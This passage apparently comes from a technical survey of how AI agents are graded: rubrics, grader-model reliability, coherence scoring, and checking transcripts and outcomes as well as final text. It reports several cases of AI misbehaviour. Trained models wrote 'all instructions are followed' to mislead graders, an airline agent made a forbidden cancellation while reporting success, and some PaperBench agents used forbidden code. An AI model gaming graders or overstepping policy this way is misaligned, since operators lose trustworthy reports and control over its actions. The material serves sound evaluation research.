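Splitting the instruction also helped people agree. Three experts judged five models' responses to 50 instructions, both with a rating from 1 to 5 and with the yes/no questions. Qin and colleagues used each set of judgments to determine which of two responses was better, or whether they tied. Agreement, measured with a version of kappa for three raters, was 0.28 with the ratings and 0.53 with the questions. The experts always gave the ratings first, so they knew the responses better when they answered the questions, which may explain some of the improvement. The questions also have to be clear. One question in the easier half of the test is whether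 a questionnaire is "helpful", and experts can easily disagree about that.

GPT-4 matched the experts' majority answer 89% of the time, compared with 84% for crowd workers. GPT-4's answers cost $19, while the experts' cost an estimated $1,416.

He, Li and colleagues (2025) extended the method to longer conversations in *AdvancedIF*, a set of 1,645 prompts. Experts wrote every prompt and its criteria, and kept only the prompts that a model had failed.

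| Type of task | Prompts | Average criteria | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One complex request | 402 | 7.4 | 1.0 |
| Conversation with instructions that carry over | 736 | 6.1 | 7.7 |
| Conversation with a system prompt | 507 | 9.8 | 11.2 |

One rubric, for a revised list of hikes in the Ozarks, has criteria for the number of hikes, their order, the format of the times, and the replacement of two trails from the previous version. The grader doesn't have to work out which earlier instructions still apply, because the expert has already done so.

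OpenAI's o3-mini grades each criterion, and a response passes only if it meets all of them. GPT-5 scored highest in the original comparison, with 86.9% on single requests but 72.8% with system prompts. These results are from 2025, so they don't show what current models can do.

The grader is a weak point. Measured against a separate set of human verdicts, o3-mini had an F1 of 0.723. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.515 before He et al. trained it on human verdicts and 0.728 afterward. When they used graders to train other models, those models began adding lines such as "all instructions are followed" to their replies, which could mislead the grader. Adding a criterion against such self-evaluation stopped this.

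### Conditions and conflicts

Many instructions apply only in certain circumstances. For example, the operator of the briefing agent might require the first paragraph to mention any profit warning the company has issued. Qi and colleagues estimate that about 43% of the requirements in real agent applications are conditional. Their grader first checks whether the condition holds. If it doesn't, the grader leaves the requirement out of the score, because counting it as met would reward the agent for doing nothing and counting it as failed would be unfair.

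The first step is easy to get wrong when the condition depends on facts outside the output. If the agent overlooks the profit warning, a grader given only the briefing will miss it too and skip the requirement, so the agent isn't penalized for the mistake the rule was meant to prevent. The grader also needs the company's announcements.

A rule may also cover only part of an output, such as a ban on jargon in the opening paragraph. *LIFT* (2026) tests rules of this kind, while IFBench applies every requirement to the whole response.

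Conflicts between operator and user are harder to grade because the right grade depends on whose instruction takes priority. Suppose the ban on investment advice comes from the operator, and the user asks whether the company's shares are a good buy. A grader given only the user's request will mark a refusal as a failure. Even with both messages, it may prioritize the wrong one, so the rubric's writer should decide the priority in advance and include a criterion such as "Declines to say whether the shares are a good buy, and still reports the results".

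A refusal can also follow one rule and break another. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* An operator's hidden prompt forbids the assistant to reveal passwords and keys from a certain file, or to mention this rule. A user asks for a payment key from the file, and the assistant refuses, citing the rule. The grader model had to judge whether the assistant had avoided quoting or paraphrasing the hidden prompt. It passed the response because the key had stayed secret, but the human verdict was a fail because the assistant had disclosed the rule.

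There is little evidence on how well graders handle genuine conflicts between instructions, because the people who build these tests mostly remove such conflicts. Zhou and colleagues filtered out illogical combinations of instructions, and He and colleagues avoided prompts with ambiguous intentions. Qi and colleagues kept rules that govern other rules, for example by giving one priority over another. They found such rules in about a quarter of their instructions, and the models they tested did worst when a rule of this kind meant following only one particular requirement.

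### Ten requirements for one briefing

Here are ten requirements for the briefing, including some that the operator might add.

| Requirement | Set by | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| At most 300 words | User | Code |
| No currency other than the euro | User | Code |
| A link after every figure | User | Code |
| Covers the quarter's results | User | Model |
| Suits a board of directors | User | Model |
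| No investment advice | Operator | Model |
| Title of at most 12 words | Operator | Code |
| Ends with the standard legal notice | Operator | Code |
| Neutral tone | Operator | Model |
| Mentions any profit warning in the first paragraph | Operator | Model, with the company's announcements |

Even when code counts the words, a person has to decide whether, for example, a 40-word legal notice counts towards the user's 300.

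Suppose all four flawed briefings from earlier meet the operator's extra rules on format and tone. The one that runs to 340 words and includes a claim that the shares look cheap meets eight of the ten requirements. It scores 0.80 on the fraction of requirements met and 0 on all-or-nothing scoring. The other three get full marks on both, even though one reports the wrong profit, because the ten requirements don't include accurate figures.

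The two scores can also rank agents differently. Suppose one agent misses exactly one requirement in every briefing, while another writes half its briefings perfectly and misses two requirements in each of the rest. Both meet 90% of the requirements, but their all-or-nothing scores are 0% and 50%. The share of requirements met is more useful if an editor will correct each briefing, since it reflects how much there is to fix. If the briefings go straight to the board, the operator probably cares more about how many have no faults. Weighted rubrics are a compromise between the two scores.

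On *AGENTIF*, o1-mini met 59.8% of the requirements but followed only 26.9% of the instructions completely. If every instruction had about 12 requirements and failures were independent, o1-mini would have followed about 0.2% of the instructions completely. Some instructions have far fewer requirements, which explains part of the difference, but the failures probably also cluster in certain instructions.

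All-or-nothing scoring is much more sensitive to the grader's mistakes. Suppose a grader model judges all ten requirements, is right on each 95% of the time, and makes its errors independently. The chance that all ten verdicts are right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A perfect briefing therefore fails about 40% of the time. A briefing with one fault passes only if the grader misses that fault and gets the other nine verdicts right, which happens 0.05 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 3% of the time. If an agent writes 70% of its briefings perfectly and makes one mistake in each of the rest, its measured all-or-nothing score will be about 43%. Its measured share of requirements met will be about 92%, much closer to the true 97%.

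If code checks five of the ten requirements without error and a model grades the other five with 95% accuracy on each, all ten verdicts are right 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time, which is another reason to use code wherever possible. Longer rubrics make at least one wrong verdict more likely. According to *LIFT*, the ComplexConstraints test has up to 40 criteria per prompt. A grader with 95% accuracy on each would get all 40 right only 13% of the time.

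Real errors aren't fully independent. A grader that misreads one paragraph may get several criteria wrong at once. When errors cluster like this, more briefings have ten correct verdicts than the formula predicts. That share could reach 95% at most, if a grader that got one verdict wrong always got all ten wrong.

### How reliable is one verdict?

The 95% in this example is an assumption, and the real figure is hard to measure. An early attempt, LLMBar, tested whether graders could choose the better of two outputs. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) collected 419 pairs in which only one output followed the instruction. Experts agreed on the answer 94% of the time. In 319 of the pairs, the wrong output was often more polished, for example because a stronger model had written it for a similar but different instruction.

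With a plain prompt, GPT-4 chose correctly on 93.5% of the ordinary pairs and 73.1% of the deceptive ones. Adding general rules to the prompt, such as putting honest execution of the instruction first, raised its accuracy on the deceptive pairs to 80.8%. ChatGPT did worse than chance on the deceptive pairs, but Zeng and colleagues had selected those pairs partly because ChatGPT got them wrong.

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) tests whether a grader can check one requirement at a time, which a comparison of two outputs doesn't show. Each of its 3,486 items has an instruction, a response and one criterion, and the grader decides whether the response meets the criterion. The criteria come from six earlier tests, including InFoBench and AdvancedIF, and people wrote or checked all of them. Nine open models wrote the responses.

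Getting human verdicts on everything would have been expensive, so models produced the labels in three steps.

1. Four models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) each judged all the criteria for a response in one pass. Pan and colleagues discarded every criterion on which the four agreed.
2. The same four models judged each remaining criterion separately and gave reasons. Where they now agreed, the item went into the easy set, which has 2,034 items.
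3. For the rest, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four models' reasons and gave their own verdicts. Where these two agreed, the item went into the hard set, which has 1,452 items. The others were dropped.

The table shows balanced accuracy for a selection of the graders. Only four were tested on both sets.

| Grader | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
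| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | | 55.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | | 73.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | | 83.0% |
| o3 | | 84.8% |

GPT-4o falls from 84.4% to 56.0%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Many tests have relied on it, including *AGENTIF*, which used the same version. It was especially weak on criteria about order, with a raw accuracy of 61%, and reached only 69% on numerical limits. Code can check many of these criteria exactly. The four graders tested on both sets did about as well on conditional requirements as they did overall.

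On the hard set, o3 ranks first, but it also helped write the labels, so its lead isn't independent evidence that it is the best grader. DeepSeek-R1 also helped write them, yet it matched them only 73.6% of the time when it judged alone. Either the other models' reasons had changed its verdicts, or its verdicts vary from one run to the next.

The low scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are also partly due to how the hard set was selected. It contains only items on which the first four models disagreed, so at least one of them was wrong on every item. The four models' average accuracy in that round therefore could not have exceeded 75%.

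Human checks suggest that the labels are often wrong. Two people judged a random sample of 160 items from both sets, and their agreed verdicts matched the labels 85% of the time. In a separate trial on disputed criteria, the method used to produce the hard labels matched people 85.4% of the time. If about 15% of the hard labels are wrong, a grader that always agreed with people would score only about 85%, so the difference between o3 and Gemini 3 Pro means very little. GPT-4o's result is more reliable, because correcting for the label errors would raise its score only to about 59% if those errors are random.

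Both sets also leave out the criteria that all four models agreed on immediately, so graders should do better on an ordinary rubric than on either set.

### One criterion at a time

Pan and colleagues also compared ways of asking for the verdicts, using a sample from both sets.

| | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria at once, verdicts only | 63.4% | 61.0% |
| All criteria at once, with written reasoning | 70.4% | 69.9% |
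| One criterion at a time, verdict only | 75.5% | 69.0% |
| One criterion at a time, with written reasoning | 82.2% | 77.4% |

Judging each criterion separately added 7 to 12 points, and written reasoning added 7 to 9. Using both also brought graders' scores closer together. When three graders judged all the requirements at once for the same responses, without reasoning, GPT-5.1 marked 55% of the requirements as met and GPT-4o marked 80%. With separate verdicts and reasoning, the range narrowed to between 62% and 74%.

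These gains probably overstate the benefit of judging criteria separately, because the labels for the easy items were made the same way. Models that had disagreed when judging all the criteria at once produced those labels by judging one criterion at a time and giving reasons. GPT-4.1 was one of these models, so it was partly being compared with its own earlier verdicts. With written reasoning, separate judging raised its accuracy from 79.8% to 95.7% on the easy items but only from 59.0% to 63.2% on the hard ones. Qwen2.5-32B had no part in the labels and gained 5 points on the hard items, so some of the benefit is probably real. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) also describes how the verdict on one criterion can change with the other criteria in the prompt, even when the response stays the same.

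Peng and colleagues provide a better test because people labelled every item. Two groups labelled the items independently, agreed on 90.4% of the labels, and then resolved their disagreements. Of the 2,458 items, 1,615 concern research reports, which average about 7,100 tokens. The others concern coding agents' transcripts, which are about seven times as long.

Putting several criteria in one prompt had small and inconsistent effects when graders assessed the reports, but on the transcripts every grader tested lost accuracy, often more than 10 points, once a prompt contained four or five criteria. A developer can therefore save money by grouping a few criteria for a 300-word briefing, but should test this first and be much more careful with a long transcript.

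The results for reports are also much better than RubricEval's. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, while the human reference score, measured against the settled labels, was 94.5%. Of the 18 graders, 17 scored above 85%, and the other, Llama-3.1-8B, did little better than guessing. The graders mostly erred by passing responses that met only part of a criterion or by adding demands that the criterion didn't contain. Different graders also made different mistakes. Among three of the strongest, the wrong verdicts on reports overlapped by only 16% on average.

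So 95% is a realistic figure for a strong grader with clear criteria, but not for every criterion in the briefing's rubric. Peng and colleagues removed criteria that called for subjective preferences or combined several conditions. They might have kept "No investment advice" if the rubric defined advice, but they probably would have removed "Suits a board of directors". To get reliable verdicts on that criterion, a developer would have to spell out what directors need, such as an explanation of any term that only an accountant would know.

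## Grading coherence

The briefing that refers to "this decline" before mentioning any decline met all ten of those requirements because none of them concerned coherence. It lacks local coherence, which requires each sentence to follow from the ones before it. A text can have local coherence and still lack global coherence, which depends on its order and purpose. If the briefing spends four paragraphs on a new warehouse and mentions the profit warning last, a director may not realise that the warning was the main news. Consistency means that a text doesn't contradict itself. A briefing is inconsistent if it reports a fall in operating profit at the top and attributes "the rise in profit" to cost cuts at the end.

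Two sentences can be enough to prove that a board briefing contradicts itself, but a grader has to read the whole briefing with the board's needs in mind to judge whether its points are in a sensible order.

### Why people disagree about coherence

Coherence has no reference answer, because the same briefing can be well ordered in many ways. Even a human-written example may be incoherent. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) collected ratings of news summaries for *SummEval*, which became a standard test for automatic graders. Three experts rated summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 5. The reference summaries averaged 3.26 for coherence, while summaries that just copied the first three sentences of the article averaged 4.16. Many of the references were bullet points run together. ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the references, had almost no rank correlation (0.07) with the experts'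 coherence ratings of the summarization systems, even with eleven references per article.

*SummEval* instructed its raters that a summary "should build from sentence to sentence to a coherent body of information". The raters also rated "consistency", but this meant agreement with the article, so it is closer to groundedness than to the absence of contradictions.

The experts' agreement across all four rated qualities was 0.41 at first, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then reviewed their largest disagreements, this time seeing one another's scores, and agreement rose to 0.71. Some of this gain may come from experts moving towards the average, a risk that Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge. The experts still disagreed most about coherence and relevance.

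Crowd workers rated the same summaries, and their scores had almost no correlation with the experts'. They gave a coherence score of 3.4 to a summary that the experts scored 5.0, and 3.2 to one with unclear pronouns that the experts scored 2.7. Their ratings also looked similar across all four qualities, perhaps because they were rating their overall impression. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, describes a similar problem. Its annotators' agreement on the four *SummEval* qualities was close to zero in earlier experiments, so the researchers kept only coherence and consistency.

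### UniEval and G-Eval

One way to automate these ratings is to train a small model on artificial examples. In *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) introduced UniEval, which answers the question "Is this a coherent summary to the document?" Its score is

score = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

where P is the probability that the model gives to each answer. The coherent training examples were reference summaries. To make incoherent ones, the researchers replaced one sentence with a sentence from a similar summary. UniEval's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.575 with the *SummEval* experts' coherence ratings. Spearman correlation compares rankings, and 1 means an identical order.

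It is less clear that UniEval learned to judge coherence itself. A version trained only to judge relevance matched the coherence ratings almost as well as one trained only on coherence (0.543 versus 0.546). The training examples for relevance, like those for coherence, had sentences swapped in from other summaries, so both versions may mainly have learned to spot sentences that don't belong.

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) needed no special training for *G-Eval*, which uses a general language model in four steps.

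1. A developer writes a prompt that describes the task and defines coherence on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. The model turns this description into a short list of evaluation steps.
3. The model receives the prompt, the steps, the article and the summary, and gives a score.
4. A program multiplies each possible score by the probability that the model gives it, and adds up the results.

Suppose the model gives the board briefing a 3 with probability 0.2, a 4 with probability 0.5 and a 5 with probability 0.3. The weighted score is

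0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1

If the probabilities for another briefing are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, its weighted score is 3.7. Both briefings would get a 4 if the program took only the most likely score. Ties like this were common because models mostly gave whole numbers, even when the prompt asked for decimals. GPT-4's probabilities weren't available at the time, so Liu and colleagues ran it 20 times on each summary and used the share of runs that gave each score as that score's probability.

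The weighted score doesn't show how certain the grader was. Probabilities of 0.9 for a 4 and 0.1 for a 5 also produce 4.1, although this grader is nearly certain of a 4.

With GPT-4, G-Eval's correlation with the experts' coherence ratings was 0.582, the best result at the time but only slightly higher than that of UniEval, a much smaller model. G-Eval's correlation fell to 0.560 without the weighting and to 0.564 without the self-written steps.

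The steps a model writes for itself should also be checked. One of them told the model to see whether the summary covered the article's key points, which tests completeness rather than coherence. People can make the same mistake when they write a prompt. An example in *TrustJudge* (2025) asks for a single coherence score covering logical flow, structure, consistency of argument, organisation and readability, so a developer couldn't tell from a low score what to fix. Where human ratings already exist, the grader should get the same instructions and scale as the human raters did. *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) found that G-Eval's fluency prompt used different instructions and a different scale from the human raters', and that this significantly lowered the correlation with their ratings.

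### How much one score can be trusted

A single coherence score from a newer model is still imprecise. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) had 25 graders rate the coherence of 250 *SummEval* summaries. The best grader matched the experts' rounded average 45% of the time, while a grader that always answered 4 would have matched it 35% of the time. Exact matching is a strict test on a five-point scale, and the graders included few flagship models and none from OpenAI. But the same graders did far better at judging facts and at choosing between two texts.

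Bellibatlu and colleagues also reworded the grading instruction, intending to keep its meaning the same. Graders repeated their score about 18 percentage points less often when the wording changed than when it stayed the same. This drop was three times as large as the one for factual questions. Most of the scores that changed moved by one point, and about 59% of the drop disappeared when the researchers reduced the scale to high (4 or 5) and low. A developer who edits the grading prompt between two versions of an agent could therefore mistake the effect of the new wording for a change in the agent's writing.

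Splitting one score into many doesn't necessarily help. Han and colleagues tested this for *DEER* on 45 long research reports, each rated by two experts. They added one element at a time to the instructions of five grader models.

| What the graders used | Correlation with experts | Agreement between graders |
|---|---|---|
| One overall judgement | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Broad dimensions added | 0.66 | 0.32 |
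| 101 detailed criteria added | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Expert guidance for the task added | 0.73 | 0.55 |

The figures cover the reports' overall quality, and coherence is only part of that. The detailed criteria were the same for every report and made little difference to the correlation. The guidance listed what a good report on its specific topic had to contain, in statements a grader could check against the text. For coherence, this suggests asking about things a grader can point to, such as two passages that conflict or a conclusion without a stated reason.

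### What is harder in a long report

Agents' reports seem to be less coherent when the agents do research than when they write from memory. In *DEER*, the grader gave Claude Opus 4.5 an average of 6.89 out of 10 for structural coherence when it wrote from memory with reasoning, and 5.89 when it worked as a research agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 7.11 to 6.53. Han and colleagues suggest that material from many sources can make the argument less clear. However, GPT-5.2's score barely fell when it had web search.

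Every system also scored higher for structure than for the soundness of its analysis. A report can have sensible headings and smooth transitions even if its conclusions don't follow from its evidence, and an overall coherence score may mostly reflect its structure.

Contradictions are a good candidate for a separate check, partly because people tend to agree on whether one is present. *LegalWiz* (2025) reports that annotators looking for contradictions within a legal document agreed on 96% of cases, with a kappa of 0.91.

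In *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025), models' accuracy at detecting contradictions within one document ranged from 0.6% to 45.6%, depending on the model and prompt. They did much better when two separate documents contradicted each other. These models are no longer current, but the result is a reason to test a grader on contradictions before relying on it.

A text with n sentences has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of sentences that could contradict each other, so a briefing of 15 sentences has 105 pairs and a report of 400 has 79,800. *LegalWiz* narrows these down in stages. A filter selects the pairs worth comparing, and a small model labels each one as a contradiction, as neutral or as one sentence implying the other. Only pairs labelled as contradictions, or labelled with a confidence of 0.7 or less, go to a large language model.

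This method can find a contradiction between pages 2 and 19 as easily as one between neighbouring sentences, if the filter keeps the pair. But it can't find a contradiction that only appears when three sentences are combined. If a report gives a quarter's revenue as €200 million on one page, its costs as €162 million on another and its operating profit as €48 million on a third, no two of these figures conflict, but revenue minus costs is €38 million. To catch such errors, a grader would have to collect the figures for each quarter, and it can leave the subtraction to code.

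Two sentences can also seem to contradict each other when they don't. "Operating profit was €38 million" and "operating profit was €170 million" can both be true if one is for the quarter and the other for the year. The grader should therefore see the text around each sentence, and it should quote both passages so that a person can check them quickly.

A grader can check conclusions by listing them and looking for the passage in the report that supports each one. Suppose the briefing says that margins will recover by summer. If it mentions a new freight contract that starts in May, the conclusion has a stated basis, though the board may find it weak. If it gives no reason, the grader can report which sentence is unsupported. This check only tests the argument in the report. To learn whether the conclusion fits the evidence the agent gathered, the grader also needs the sources, as SmoothScore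 does.

When different models or separate calls write a report's sections, each section can be coherent even if the whole report isn't. One section may use "profit" to mean operating profit and another to mean profit after tax, or both may introduce the same freight contract as if for the first time. A grader that reads one section at a time will miss these problems. It needs the full report, or at least a list of each section's definitions, main figures and conclusions.

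### Damaging a text on purpose

A developer can test whether a grader detects incoherence without human ratings. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) shuffles the sentences of a good text and asks the grader which version is better. The grader sees each pair twice, with the order of the versions reversed, to reveal any tendency to choose the first one. In a small trial that mixed shuffling with four other kinds of damage, a 7-billion-parameter model chose correctly about 82% of the time in English but gave the same verdict in both orders for only 63% of the pairs. The test assumes that shuffling always makes a text worse, which may not be true of a briefing made up of separate bullet points.

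Shuffling is also a rather crude way to damage a text. In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) damaged 500 passages of 100 to 400 words in nine ways, some of which left every sentence fluent. They also paraphrased the passages, because a good grader should react to damage but not to rewording that preserves the meaning.

The table shows results for seven kinds of damage. Each number is the gap between the average score of the damaged texts and that of ordinary human texts, relative to how much two sets of ordinary texts differ by chance. Higher numbers mean that the scores distinguish the damaged texts more clearly. The direct grader and G-Eval both used Qwen3.5-27B.

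| Change to the text | Direct score, 0 to 10 | G-Eval | UniEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless paraphrase | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Cause and effect reversed | 9.5 | 5.2 | −0.2 |
| Contradiction added | 16.2 | 9.9 | 1.8 |
| Topic drifts | 16.9 | 18.8 | 11.2 |
| Transitions broken | 26.0 | 33.9 | 4.3 |
| Sentences shuffled | 28.1 | 41.4 | 6.5 |
| Words shuffled | 40.0 | 49.2 | 41.1 |
| Sentences repeated | 42.6 | 62.2 | 23.2 |

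The two Qwen graders' scores depend on more than fluency. A purely statistical measure of word predictability was no more sensitive to contradictions (1.1) than to paraphrases (1.4), while both graders were sensitive to every kind of damage. They were least sensitive to contradictions and reversed causes, where the text still reads well. UniEval detected neither, but the test used an intermediate version that had not yet been trained on swapped sentences.

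Those are the faults that matter most to a board. "Margins fell because freight costs rose" and "freight costs rose because margins fell" are equally fluent, but only the first makes sense. The results are averages over many heavily damaged texts, so they don't show how often a grader would mark down a single briefing with one contradiction. They also don't show how graders perform when the conflicting passages are pages apart.

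A model may detect incoherence that its score as a grader doesn't reflect. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) found that models treat an event as less likely when it doesn't fit the story so far. Liu and colleagues compared the same Qwen model's internal activations on damaged and human texts. The measured reaction to contradictions was 84.3, about five times that of the direct score. Their method compares whole collections of texts, so it can't grade a single briefing.

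### When quality is a matter of reading

Even careful readers sometimes can't settle whether a text is coherent by pointing to a fault. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models write one-sentence interpretations of what mathematics teachers and their interviewers were trying to say. Three trained people rated each of 60 interpretations for accuracy, nuance and coherence.

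The reliability of a single person's coherence rating, measured by intraclass correlation, was only 0.49. Averaging several people's ratings helps, by an amount that a standard formula predicts. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of k raters is

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

With three raters, this gives 3 × 0.49 / (1 + 2 × 0.49), or about 0.74, as the study reports. A developer who checks a grader against one person's opinion of a briefing may therefore blame the grader for disagreeing where a second person would have disagreed too.

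The grader in this study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet running in an Amazon evaluation service, gave 59 of the 60 interpretations the top score for coherence, usually explaining that they contained no contradictions or obvious errors of reasoning. Human raters also considered clarity and whether the sentence suited its context. Gemini 2.5 Pro often stopped in the middle of a sentence, yet the grader gave its 712 interpretations an average coherence score of 4.88 out of 5. Human raters gave the sample of its interpretations 4.06.

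The grader and people both ranked Gemini last for coherence, so the grader's scores weren't meaningless. But the correlation between its coherence scores and people's was only 0.36 across the five models, which are too few to distinguish that from chance. Its faithfulness and correctness scores each had a correlation of 0.90 with people's coherence ratings. This could be luck with so few models, but choosing a grader's coherence score just because of its name would be risky.

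## Grading what the agent did as well as what it wrote

An airline customer asks an agent to cancel a reservation. The airline's policy doesn't allow the cancellation, so the agent should refuse, but it cancels the reservation anyway and ends the conversation politely. Its final message coherently and accurately reports that it did what the customer asked, so a grader that reads only that message has little reason to fail the agent.

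This case comes from *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), a study of customer-service agents. The same thing could happen with the board briefing if the operator lets the agent send it. An agent that emails the unpublished results to the whole company has made a serious mistake, but the mistake doesn't make the text of the briefing any worse.

### Text, transcript and outcome

A developer can grade the final text, the transcript or the outcome, and each shows something different about the cancellation.

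| What the grader examines | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Final text | The agent told the customer that it had cancelled the reservation | Whether it really did, and whether the policy allowed it |
| Transcript | The agent called the cancellation tool, with or without checking the conditions first | Effects that no tool result records |
| Outcome | The reservation is gone from the database | How the agent got there and how it treated the customer |

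An agent can reach the correct outcome through a bad process. If the customer is honest, an agent that issues a refund without verifying their identity leaves the database in the same state as one that checks first. Im cites a separate analysis of the same airline tasks, in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data broke the policy even though the final database was correct.

The transcript can also reveal cheating. *PaperBench* asks agents to rebuild a paper's experiments without using the original authors' code. Starace and colleagues searched the logs of 646 runs for forbidden web addresses and, after manual review, disqualified 10 runs. The submitted code alone might not have shown where it came from.

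Developers therefore often grade more than one of the three. For an agent that handles refunds, Anthropic suggests using code to confirm that the database shows a processed refund and a resolved ticket, and that the transcript shows an identity check and a refund of at most $100. A grader model then judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly.

### Four scores for the same conversations

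A live service usually has no answer key for each conversation, so many operators rely on a grader model that reads the transcript. Im tested how well this works on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which one model plays a customer and an agent answers, looks up records and changes them. Im ran two agents (GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini) on 50 airline and 40 retail tasks, repeating each task three times in each of four setups with different safeguards. Im scored each of the resulting 2,160 conversations in four ways.

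- **The benchmark's own scoring** compares the final database and the agent's actions with an answer key.
- **A grader model**, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the conversation and the tool calls, and gives a pass or a fail. It judges every conversation twice, and a tie counts as a pass.
- **The same grader with the policy** also receives the airline's or shop's full rules.
- **A simple rule**, with no model, compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one. It passes the conversation if the answers match.

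When run twice, the grader model gave the same verdict on 98.2% of the conversations, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2%, so random variation can't explain the gap. The grader passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 that the benchmark passed.

To find out which was right, two people independently labelled 120 of the conversations. They judged whether the agent had handled the task correctly, complied with the policy, and made the right decision about changing data. They saw the policy and the transcript but no automatic verdicts. The table shows how often each method agreed with their settled labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations.

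| | Task handled correctly | Right decision about changing data |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own scoring | 81.8% | 75.8% |
| Simple rule | 76.6% | 70.8% |
| Grader model with the policy | 62.2% | 60.0% |
| Grader model | 58.4% | 57.5% |
| Answering "yes" every time | 56.8% | 55.6% |

The grader model did barely better than a program that approves everything. On compliance with the policy, none of the four methods beat that program, which scored 68.8%. The two annotators also found compliance hard to judge. Even after clarifying their criteria and trying again, they agreed on 74% of the conversations, with a kappa of only 0.31. They were Im and a colleague, so an outside team might have judged some cases differently.

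### Forbidden changes

The sample included 11 conversations in which the agent made a change it should not have made, like the cancellation. The grader model passed all 11, with or without the policy. Im's program had shortened long tool results and transcripts, which might have hidden the evidence, so Im repeated the test with complete transcripts and added two stronger models.

| Grader | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct conversations failed, of 55 |
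|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly better than the older models but still passed more than half of the forbidden changes. With the policy, it caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that people judged entirely correct. An operator who used it would have to review many false alarms. Some of these may reflect different standards. The annotators had agreed to accept a conversation if its final state complied with the policy, even if the agent had made and corrected a mistake, but the grader may have failed conversations for such mistakes.

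The way Im chose the 11 conversations guaranteed the rule's perfect result. Im included a conversation only if the agent had made a change that the task did not call for, and the rule fails every conversation of that kind. A fairer test is the full set of 53 conversations in which people judged the decision about changing data to be wrong. The rule caught 24 of these, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, and the benchmark's own scoring caught 40. The rule passes an agent that makes a required change with the wrong content, such as returning the wrong pair of shoes, or at the wrong time, which explains 25 of the 29 conversations it missed.

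Applying the rule also requires knowing beforehand whether a change is expected. In τ²-bench, the answer key supplies this for every task. Im suggests that a live service could specify it for each type of request, but "cancel my reservation" is one type of request, and the policy allows it for some tickets and forbids it for others. The operator would need code that looks up the ticket and applies the policy's conditions. This code is worth writing where the conditions are clear, such as the fare class or the time since booking, but it is much harder to write where the policy leaves room for judgment.

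All the graders in this study came from one company, and the agents were older models. Newer graders may do better. The sample of 120 conversations is also too small to show whether GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy is better or worse than the rule overall. The study is still good evidence that a grader reading a polite transcript can miss the mistake that matters most to the operator.

Im also tried using a model to check each change before the agent made it. Without such safeguards, agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of conversations, and the safeguards didn't reduce this significantly. In one retail conversation, the checking model rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm that the order was still pending. The program had cut a tool result off at 800 characters, and the order's status began at character 950. Developers should read the exact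 prompt a grader received before attributing a bad verdict to the grader.

### Rules that reject good work

Rules that check the result can also be too strict. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 transcripts from four web agents on tasks from five benchmarks. Experts labelled each run for success, unwanted side effects and pointless repetition. The table compares their verdicts on success with those of the benchmarks' own rules and the two graders that wrongly passed the fewest runs.

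| Grader | Share of its passes that were real successes | Share of real successes that it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.4% | 76.3% |

The rules rejected almost half of the successful runs. For example, an agent asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine might answer in a full sentence that it is Acadia National Park. The rule marks this answer wrong because it accepts only the park's name. The grader models made the opposite error, and about 30% of the runs they passed had failed.

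These errors don't cancel out when a developer compares agents. Here are the success rates on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as grader | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
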